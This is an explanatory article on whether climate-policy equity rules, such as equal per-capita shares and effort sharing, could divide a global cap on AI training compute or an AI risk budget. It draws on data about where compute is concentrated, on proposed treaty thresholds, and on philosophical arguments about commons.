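# Equity frameworks for allocating a global compute or AI risk budget

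## Carbon budgets and proposed limits on AI

An equity framework is a rule for dividing something limited among countries on stated grounds of fairness. The best-developed examples come from climate policy. Since the early 1990s, diplomats and researchers have argued over how much carbon dioxide each country may still emit and who should pay for emitting less. Climate equity rules could in principle also divide a worldwide limit on the computing power used to build AI. They could also divide a risk budget, meaning the highest total probability of catastrophe from AI that the world accepts over a period. Neither limit exists, and very little published work applies the climate rules to either.

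Three climate schemes are the main candidates for allocating a global compute or AI risk budget. Equal per-capita shares give each country an allowance in proportion to its population. Contraction and convergence starts from countries' current shares of emissions and moves them to equal shares per person by an agreed date, while total emissions follow an agreed path. Greenhouse Development Rights divide the burden of cutting emissions according to each country's responsibility for past emissions and capacity to pay, and exempt income and emissions below a development threshold.

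### Dividing a carbon budget

A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Such a budget is possible because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that warming depends roughly on total emissions to date, and hardly at all on when or where they occurred. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, estimated the remaining budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, which would use up that budget in about twelve years.

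Under a fixed carbon budget, every tonne that one country emits leaves a tonne less for the others. Without an agreed division, the budget goes to whoever emits first. Climate scientists can calculate the total once governments have chosen a temperature limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, but they cannot determine each country's share from the science alone.

Negotiators can use resource sharing, which divides the right to emit by allotting each country a number of tonnes, or effort sharing, which divides the work of staying within the limit, measured in tonnes cut or in money.

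Take two invented countries, North and South, with equal populations. With no limit North would emit 80 units and South 40, and the agreed total is 60. Sharing the resource equally per head gives each country 30. Sharing the effort begins from the 60 units that have to go. If North, as the richer country and the older polluter, takes on 90 percent of them, it gives up 54 and keeps 26, while South gives up 6 and keeps 34. So far the two answers lie close together. Now suppose that South is growing faster and would emit 60 units rather than 40. The resource split is still 30 and 30. The effort, however, has risen to 80 units and North's part of it to 72, so that North keeps 8 units and South keeps 52. (North need not make all those cuts at home. It could pay for some of them in South.)

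Effort sharing requires a baseline, which is a forecast of what each country would emit if there were no limit. This is a weakness, because the baseline describes a situation that never occurs, and governments that expect to bear part of the effort have a reason to forecast high. Resource sharing per person requires only population figures, but it ignores countries' past emissions and their ability to pay for cuts, which many developing countries consider the central issues.

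Diplomats express that point as the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries have a duty to protect the climate, but their duties differ because they have contributed unequally to the problem and have unequal means of dealing with it. Governments wrote the phrase into the UN climate convention of 1992. According to Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, developing nations rallied behind the principle on the reasoning that industrialised countries had produced the existing stock of greenhouse gases and should therefore commit to cuts and finance. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle most strictly, with binding targets for industrialised countries alone, whereas the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. The principle does not specify how much duties should differ, and the formulas in the climate literature are attempts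 to fill that gap.

### Compute and the case for limiting it

Compute is short for computing power. AI developers use it in two phases. During training, their computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. During inference, the finished model carries out tasks such as answering a question or writing a program. Both phases run on AI chips, specialised processors that companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands.

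Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those at or near the largest scale of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It put the largest run it knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2×10^15 low-precision operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month for a run of that size. Real runs take longer because chips reach only part of their peak speed.

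Most people who want to limit training compute fear that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. Models have improved fairly predictably with more training compute, so limiting compute should slow the growth of their abilities, including dangerous ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

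Compute is also the input that regulators can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the other two technical inputs, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and use without limiting anyone else's use. Chips are physical, and inspectors can find a cluster large enough for frontier training because it fills a big building and draws a great deal of electricity. Its owner can deny others access, and officials can count the operations it performs. The supply chain is also highly concentrated, with a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricating almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

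Compute resembles carbon dioxide in some ways, since officials can measure it and, under a fixed total, one country's use would leave less for the rest. The resemblance does not extend to the trained models that compute produces, which are as easy to copy as any other file.

Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development across countries among the things that control over compute could achieve, but they do not argue for a cap and disagree with one another about which of these changes would be desirable. They also describe weaknesses in compute controls. Better algorithms and chips let a developer get more out of the same allowance or the same money. Some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Controls also give developers and governments a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or build a separate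 supply chain.

### Where the compute is

Any scheme for dividing compute would start from a very unequal position. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. These estimates date from October 2026 and draw on customs records. For comparison, the United States accounts for about 4 percent of the world's population and roughly an eighth of global carbon dioxide emissions.

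The gap seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026) on the same data, reports that the United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. According to the report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but a much smaller share of computing power, because Chinese buyers depend on weaker chips. Allocating a number of chips would therefore produce a very different result from allocating a number of operations.

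Some rich countries also have little advanced compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025 and less than 5 percent in the European Union. All the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the developer Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation. By this measure Italy is much closer to Kenya than to the United States, so the climate convention's old division between industrialised and developing countries would fit compute badly.

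Data on chip ownership describe companies rather than countries. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, uses an estimate of 20.2 million "H100-equivalents" for the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. In this unit, as explained in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter.

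All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate leaves out the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad and the chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. The smuggled amount is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to a little over 8 percent.

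Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these median estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
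| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Five developers from one country hold a total of about 6.1 million, or three-tenths of the stock that Cottier uses. The margins of error are wide, and the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

None of these figures isolates training compute. Companies use the same chips for training and inference, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development. Within research and development, OpenAI used more compute in 2024 for experiments than for final training runs. National shares of training compute can therefore only be guessed, but they are probably more unequal than national shares of chips, since few countries have a company that trains frontier models.

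The figures also go out of date quickly. World emissions change by a percent or two in a normal year, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter is doubling every nine months. A treaty based on current use would have to fix a date, and moving that date by a year could matter a good deal to a country that had just begun to build capacity.

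### Calls for differentiated duties in AI

Ray's 2022 proposal was an early attempt to bring common but differentiated responsibilities into AI policy, though it concerned the carbon footprint of data centres rather than the amount of compute. The principle came up again in a broader form in July 2026, at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Two networks of civil-society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed a joint statement to the meeting. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) sets out the statement's demands.

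The networks want the principle to guide international cooperation on AI between developed and developing countries. This would mean worldwide commitments to support AI infrastructure and models run by communities in the South. They also ask for "a global facility for public compute", a network of research centres with a central hub, where researchers from developing countries could use the machines. The only prohibition they propose that applies directly to AI systems is a moratorium on the sale and use of those that pose a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons. It would restrict what people do with AI, regardless of how much compute went into it.

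The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, spoke at the same meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) does not use the phrase about differentiated responsibilities, but several of its seven requests express a similar idea. The South Centre asks for wider access to finance for AI infrastructure, including through a proposed Global Fund on AI, and for mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology. It also asks that countries treat AI training data as a sovereign resource and receive a fair share of what others earn from it. The remaining requests cover partnerships for building skills, open-source AI, compatible rather than uniform regulation, and a real role for developing countries in writing standards and safety evaluations.

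Both statements call for access and differentiated duties. Neither proposes a cap on training compute or national quotas under one, so signing them does not imply support for such a scheme. Some signatories might well oppose it if they saw it as a way to preserve the current international order.

The grounds also differ from those in the climate case, where developing countries argued that rich countries had done the damage and should bear the cost. Lean reports that the two networks argue mainly from the South's contribution to AI. They say the South supplies minerals, land, energy, water and the badly paid labour that prepares training data, but gets neither a voice nor a fair return. This is a claim to a share of the proceeds, and it would hold even if AI never harmed anyone. It therefore gives little guidance on how to divide a limit meant to prevent harm.

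Others want compute to stay concentrated, provided it is in the right places. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies to keep most of the world's AI infrastructure among its members. They specify that they want a shift in relative position, not a faster build-out overall. They argue that authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression and military dominance, and that catastrophic accidents would be more likely if such governments led the race, because they tend to suppress dissent and hide failures. On this argument, a country's claim to compute depends on how it is governed, which is not a criterion in any of the three climate schemes.

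## What a compute cap limits, and in what unit

People use the phrase "compute cap" for three rules. A per-run ceiling forbids any single training run above a stated amount of compute. An aggregate compute budget limits all countries' combined training compute over a period, such as a year. A chip limit restricts how many AI chips exist, or how many a country may hold, regardless of how they are used. The climate schemes divide a total, so they apply directly to an aggregate budget and, with some adjustment, to a stock of chips. Most published proposals recommend a per-run ceiling, which doesn't set a total to divide.

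### Ceilings on single training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which member states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither.

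The ceiling is one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. It is also below the roughly 4×10^24 FLOP used to train R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to make runs of the permitted size more capable.

Other proposals would set the ceiling higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which, including the MIRI draft, specify thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets an initial ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) set it at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the MIRI draft.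 They also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. Hardware running at the lower of these speeds would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. None of the thresholds in the comparison is a total for a country or for the world.

Existing law does not cap training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model takes on extra duties but may still train it. A US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked it.

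A per-run ceiling sets the same limit for every developer, and one developer's permitted run does not reduce what others are allowed to run. If the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 ran at full speed for a year, they could perform about 6×10^29 operations, enough for some 600,000 runs at the MIRI ceiling. Real chips fall well short of full speed and most are used for other work, but even 6,000 runs a year would be enough that countries would not need to ration them.

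### Inequality under a uniform ceiling

A ceiling that is the same for everyone can still leave countries in very unequal positions, partly because of the models that already exist. The MIRI draft would let people keep using these models and let their owners train them further, with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, meaning any training after the initial run. A company that had built a model with 5×10^26 FLOP would therefore keep it, while a newcomer could never use more than 10^24 FLOP to build its own. Keeping that advantage would take little hardware. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Newcomers could use models that had been published for anyone to download, but they would need the owner's permission to use the others.

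The draft would also require any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. It tolerates unmonitored clusters of 16 because one running at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Countries that already have large data centres would keep them, subject to inspection, and countries outside the agreement could not obtain the chips. The ceiling would not move any computing power to member states that have little.

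Monitoring need not be the same everywhere either. A version of the treaty on the website of the MIRI-linked book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows special arrangements at sites such as military data centres. The commentary to its *Article VII* acknowledges that different verification rules could weaken the treaty if countries saw them as unfair, especially if the process for setting them was unbalanced.

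The greatest inequality is in who makes the decisions. Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that sets thresholds. No one could start a run above 10^22 FLOP until inspectors from both countries were present and had approved it in writing. An Indian laboratory planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would therefore need permission from both governments. An American laboratory would also need Chinese consent, but its own government would have an inspector present and a seat on the council.

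The drafters defend this arrangement on practical grounds, because the United States and China lead AI development, no agreement could work without them, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. Other states could join later, and the council's members would pay the regular budget. These are good reasons to expect the two powers to insist on such a council, but not reasons for the other member states to regard its decisions as fair. Those states would probably cite the UN climate convention, where nearly 200 parties decide by consensus, as a precedent.

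### Limits on chips

A chip limit can apply to production, exports or the stock that a country holds. Koopmanschap and Barten find caps on chip production in two of the eight proposals. The US government has come closest to national limits in practice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI computing power to most countries, but the next administration withdrew it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* reports that later US licence conditions for Nvidia's H200 chip limit exports to China to 50 percent of the amount sold to American customers. These conditions give China a national chip allowance with an explicit formula, but the US set it alone and equity was not the purpose.

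The case for limiting chips as well as training runs depends on what happens to unused capacity. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends a plan in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Both would declare their compute, let inspectors count their chips and train models only in audited clusters. The number of chips would keep growing. Gan (2026) modeled such a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* to estimate how long it could last.

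In Gan's model, one country begins six months behind the other, and installed compute doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. The leader would have less time to discover the breach and respond, so both sides would have to pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months. Gan's inputs are assumptions, so these durations are only illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible for any rule that restricts training while chips accumulate.

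The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* emphasises building many data centres and suppressing better algorithms. A commenter on its announcement would instead have governments severely restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Such a restriction would create a scarce total to divide, like the totals in the climate schemes. If governments simply froze the existing stock, the United States would keep most of it.

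Officials would first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but have identified the buildings for only 15 percent. That search covered only large sites, and a thorough official search would find more. Satellites can reliably identify a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. A facility with 100 fits into a shipping container and has no distinctive features visible from outside.

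### FLOP, chips and effective compute as units

Whatever the cap applies to, its unit affects each country's share. A good unit would be measurable, track the capability of the resulting models and not favour one country over another. FLOP, chips and effective compute each fail at least one of these tests.

FLOP are fairly easy to count. An inspector can estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and what fraction of that speed they reached. The count is somewhat open to dispute because the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits. Scher and colleagues address this by converting all operations to a standard 16-bit format and using the higher of that figure and the raw count.

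A FLOP count is a poor guide to capability when developers use different methods. Measuring emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide doesn't have this problem. Suppose two countries each receive 50 units of training compute, and one has algorithms four times as efficient. Its 50 units achieve as much as 200 would in the other country. Equal allowances in FLOP therefore favour the country with the better algorithms, which will usually be the country that already leads.

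Chips are easier to see and count than operations, but they are less closely tied to capability. Training and inference use the same chips, so one country might use its whole allowance to run models in hospitals and offices while another with the same number of chips trained new models all year. A limit on the raw number would also favour countries that can buy the newest chips over those, such as China, that depend on weaker ones. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for differences in speed, but not for differences in memory or in the connections between chips, which can limit how much of that speed a training run can use. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider measures of memory and connections useful for secondary checks but too complicated for the main threshold.

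Effective compute is an attempt to count what a developer gets out of its operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by Anson Ho from February 2026, gives the usual definition:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is relative to a reference method. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute to reach the same capability, the gain is 4, and 50 units of training compute count as 200 units of effective compute. An allowance set in effective compute would remove the advantage of better algorithms.

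The formula treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more training compute, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes is valid only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Experiments suggest it is not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer ways of building language models and estimates that a decade of progress made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the frontier. For a small run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold. The frontier figure is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below frontier scale. If the pattern holds, a country limited to small runs benefits less from the world's published algorithms than a country that can do large ones, and no single conversion factor would be right for both.

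Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a further problem because developers normally leave the larger model's compute out of the count. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Under national allowances, a country with access to a strong foreign model could therefore appear extremely efficient, even though much of its success depended on compute that another country had used.

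Measuring effective compute would also require developers to reveal their methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. They would have reason to understate their efficiency, since a lower figure would entitle them to more operations. Baselines in effort sharing have the same weakness. A treaty would therefore probably have to use FLOP or H100-equivalents, even though effective compute is closer to what an equitable division should equalise.

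### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms also let developers do more under a fixed cap over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run that needs 300 units today will need 300/g^t units after t years to reach the same capability. At a threefold yearly gain, that is 100 units after one year, 33 after two and 11 after three. A budget of 1,000 units, which covers three such runs today, would then cover 90. To keep the budget equivalent to 1,000 of today's units, governments would have to cut it to 37 units within those three years.

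The threefold figure comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which most authors round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

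Several newer estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about sixfold a year for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a simpler check, finding models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. The yearly reductions in compute range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper warns that this method is quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold, using the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. After reviewing this literature, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

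The choice among these figures makes an enormous difference to the life of a cap:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Units needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| 3-fold | 100 | 33 | 11 |
| 10-fold | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 60-fold | 5 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, then after three years a run at the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match what 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed ceiling, can achieve today.

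There are two reasons to treat the high estimates with caution. First, the data are thin, since companies rarely publish their training compute and statisticians often have only a handful of models from which to estimate a trend. Ho mentions a criticism of his earlier work that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated. Second, past rates may not predict progress under a cap. If many improvements help mainly at large scale, then part of the measured gain came from the growth of training runs, and stopping that growth would slow further gains. However, Ho attributes much of the rest to better training data, which a limit on compute would slow less.

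Governments could respond by lowering the cap regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would revise the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the council would have to approve the change for it to last more than thirty days. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, because otherwise the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would fall to a third of its size each year, until they had to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Barnett thinks any pause of more than a few months would require some restriction on research.

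Regular cuts to a compute cap would affect equity in ways that carbon budgets do not. Each cut would constrain countries that had not yet trained a frontier model, while countries that had trained one under the earlier, looser cap would keep it. A late starter might have its allowance reduced just as it acquired the staff and power stations to use it. Leaving the cap unchanged would help late starters, who could reach today's frontier with less and less compute, but the cap would no longer serve its purpose as a safety measure.

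### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers now put considerable compute into post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. An aggregate budget therefore has to include post-training, or a country could train a modest model within its allowance and then improve it with compute that the budget doesn't count.

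Inference is harder to deal with. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU and US thresholds and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that all three count training compute and ignore inference. Yet a developer can often get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. In Ansari's example, a capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers straight away, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use much more compute for each answer.

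A training budget leaves the existing distribution of chips unchanged, which matters for equity. If two countries had equal training allowances but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run its models for longer on each problem or run many more copies. The effect would be similar to having a better algorithm, and it would again favor the country that was already ahead.

A cap that included inference would close this gap, but it would restrict ordinary uses of AI, which few supporters of a cap want. It would also loosen over time as algorithms improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given test result falls fivefold to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold of this. As a partial solution, Barnett suggests that if dangerous capabilities require a great deal of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters,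 which inspectors would already be monitoring for training. Governments could then monitor only the largest sites and leave everyday use alone.

### The four-country example

An invented example with four countries, A, B, C and D, lets us compare the allocation schemes on the same numbers. Together the countries currently use 2,000 units of training compute a year, and they have agreed to cap the total at 1,000. The cap applies to aggregate compute because that is the kind of cap the schemes can divide. A unit is a fixed number of FLOP, and the total includes post-training but not inference. A frontier training run takes 300 units, and all four countries have equally efficient algorithms unless the text states otherwise.

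| Country | Population (millions) | Current use (units a year) | Share of current use | Units per million people | Frontier runs within current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1,400 | 70% | 28 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 400 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 500 | 160 | 8% | 0.32 | 0 |
| D | 250 | 40 | 2% | 0.16 | 0 |
| World | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 2 | 5 |

A per-run ceiling of 300 units would not reduce the total. A could still make four runs of the permitted size and spend its remaining 200 units on smaller ones. The budget of 1,000 units forces at least one country to give up compute. If every country halved its use, A would keep 700 units, enough for two frontier runs, while B would drop to 200 and could no longer make one.

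## Equal compute shares per person

Equal per-capita shares have the simplest formula of the three climate schemes:

allowance = cap × (country's population ÷ world population)

In the four-country example, this gives each country one unit for every million inhabitants.

| Country | Current use | Allowance | Change | Frontier runs within allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 50 | −96% | 0 |
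| B | 400 | 200 | −50% | 0 |
| C | 160 | 500 | +213% | 1 |
| D | 40 | 250 | +525% | 0 |

Country A, which now makes four frontier runs a year, would have enough compute for a sixth of one. C and D would receive 550 units more than they use, and C would become the only country with enough for a frontier run.

The real figures are almost as lopsided as the invented ones. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and 72 percent of its AI compute, so it would have to give up about 94 percent of that compute even if the world total stayed the same. The same calculation for its carbon dioxide emissions gives a cut of about two-thirds. Chip shares are only a rough guide to training compute, but equal shares per person would clearly require a much larger cut from the United States in compute than in emissions.

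Equal shares are nonetheless a mainstream idea in climate policy. *Demographic Change, Carbon Convergence and Climate Policy* (Liu, 2020) cites a survey of more than forty climate proposals, about a quarter of which distribute emission rights by population. Some of these phase in equal shares over decades, as contraction and convergence does.

### The argument for equal shares of the atmosphere

The classic statement of the equal-shares view is *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991), by two Indian environmentalists at the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi. It was a reply to the World Resources Institute, an American research group that had ranked India and China among the five largest contributors to global warming.

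They objected to how the institute accounted for the natural absorption of carbon dioxide. By the institute's figures, the world produced 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and oceans and vegetation absorbed 17,500 million of them. The institute divided the remainder among countries in proportion to their total emissions. In effect, this credited the absorption to countries in the same proportion, so the largest polluters got the most credit. The United States was credited with 2,519 million tonnes, and India, with 3.4 times as many people, with 604 million.

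Agarwal and Narain divided the absorption by population instead. This would give the United States about 830 million tonnes and India about 2,800 million, far more than India emitted. After they also divided the unused shares among the heavy emitters, India's net contribution from all greenhouse gases fell from 230 million tonnes of carbon equivalent to 0.7 million, while the American figure rose from 1,000 million to 1,532 million. They proposed giving every country a quota on this basis to use or sell.

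With the additions of later defenders, the argument has five premises:

1. The capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a commons that nobody made.
2. Nobody has a prior claim to it.
3. One person's use of it leaves less for others.
4. No difference between people justifies unequal shares.
5. States hold the shares on behalf of their citizens.

Defenders have usually treated the equality of claims as obvious. Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who calls it "self-evidently fair", at least as a starting point. The political theorist Steve Vanderheiden gives more of a reason, starting from the view that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field, so the natural distribution of resources has no moral standing. Many people resist that view because it conflicts with a state's rights over its own territory,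 but Vanderheiden thinks the atmosphere avoids this conflict because it lies in no state's territory. Mathie points out that this argument still comes close to assuming its conclusion, that nobody has a valid claim to a larger share.

### Ownership of forests and chips

Even in the climate case, the commons premise is disputable. The philosopher Megan Blomfield, summarising her 2013 paper in the University of Bristol's *Sharing the world's natural resources*, observes that oceans, soils and plants absorb carbon dioxide, not the atmosphere. The oceans may be a commons, but most soils and forests lie within national borders. Brazil could therefore claim a larger allowance because of the Amazon, especially since keeping a forest means giving up other uses of the land. International law would probably favour Brazil, as it lets countries own the oil and gas beneath them. Blomfield concludes that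 nobody can settle emission shares fairly without also asking who should own fossil fuels and other natural resources.

Mathie defends equal shares against this objection. A forest absorbs carbon dioxide from every country, and no government can reserve that absorption for its own nationals, so in practice the forest works like a commons. States also have generally not earned a special claim to their forests by creating them, since their citizens did not plant most of them. This is a fairly good reply for forests.

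The argument for sharing a global commons equally does not apply well to chips. Engineers designed them, factories made them and companies paid for them, so claims based on having created the resource are strong for a data centre, though weak for the Amazon. Owners can also exclude others with a locked door or a password, and Mathie defines a global commons partly by the difficulty of excluding anyone, so compute does not meet that definition.

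Compute is also scarce in a different way from the atmosphere. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips each year, so a large order from A may delay one from D. But manufacturers keep adding capacity, and A's training runs this year do not prevent D from buying chips in five years. Under a cap, one country's use would leave less for the others only because governments had fixed the total.

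The premise that nobody has a prior claim is also weak for compute. Some philosophers reject it even for emissions. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011) uses John Locke's theory of property to defend grandfathering, which bases future allowances on past use. Locke held that people can come to own land by working it, provided they leave enough and as good for others. This account fits building a chip plant much better than burning coal, which is odd to describe as working the atmosphere.

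An egalitarian can answer that people never had an equal opportunity to build one. Mathie gives the example of a musician from Qatar, who cannot earn extra emission rights by tending a rainforest because Qatar has none. An engineer born in D likewise had little chance of founding a chip company. The companies that succeeded also relied on other people's contributions, including the minerals and badly paid data work that civil-society groups from the South emphasise. These are reasons to tax the owners or share their profits, but they do not justify equal shares of compute per person, because neither bad luck nor contributions to AI are spread evenly across the world's population.

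### The world's tolerance of danger as the commons

A defender of equal shares can reply that chips are analogous to power stations, not to the atmosphere. Companies build and own power stations too, and Agarwal and Narain wanted to divide the limited capacity to absorb emissions, not the stations themselves. The equivalent scarce, shared resource in AI would be the amount of danger the world is prepared to tolerate. Nobody made or owns it, and everyone would suffer if a developer used too much of it. Little published work on AI makes this argument, but it is the best available way to repair the commons premise.

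A risk budget handles ownership well, because owning chips would not entitle a company to all the permitted risk, just as owning a trawler does not entitle anyone to all the fish. It also restores real scarcity. If governments will accept only a limited total risk, a hazardous training run in one country leaves less room for hazardous runs elsewhere.

The repair leads away from equal shares of compute, though, because danger is not proportional to compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, but the risk from a unit of compute depends on how it is used and how careful the developer is. A single run of 300 units might produce a dangerous model, while 300 runs of one unit each might carry almost no risk. If B spent its 200 units every year on small, harmless models and C spent 300 of its 500 on one frontier run, C would have used far more of the world's tolerance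 for risk, though both kept to the rule of one unit per million people.

In their 1991 paper, Agarwal and Narain calculated no allowances for CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat, because, they said, no natural process absorbs them. They proposed that no country be allowed to produce such chemicals. If each frontier run adds to the danger and nothing reduces it, the same reasoning gives every country an allowance of zero, which is close to what the MIRI draft treaty would do at the frontier. Equal shares make sense only if governments first accept some level of danger, as they accept some warming when they set a carbon budget.

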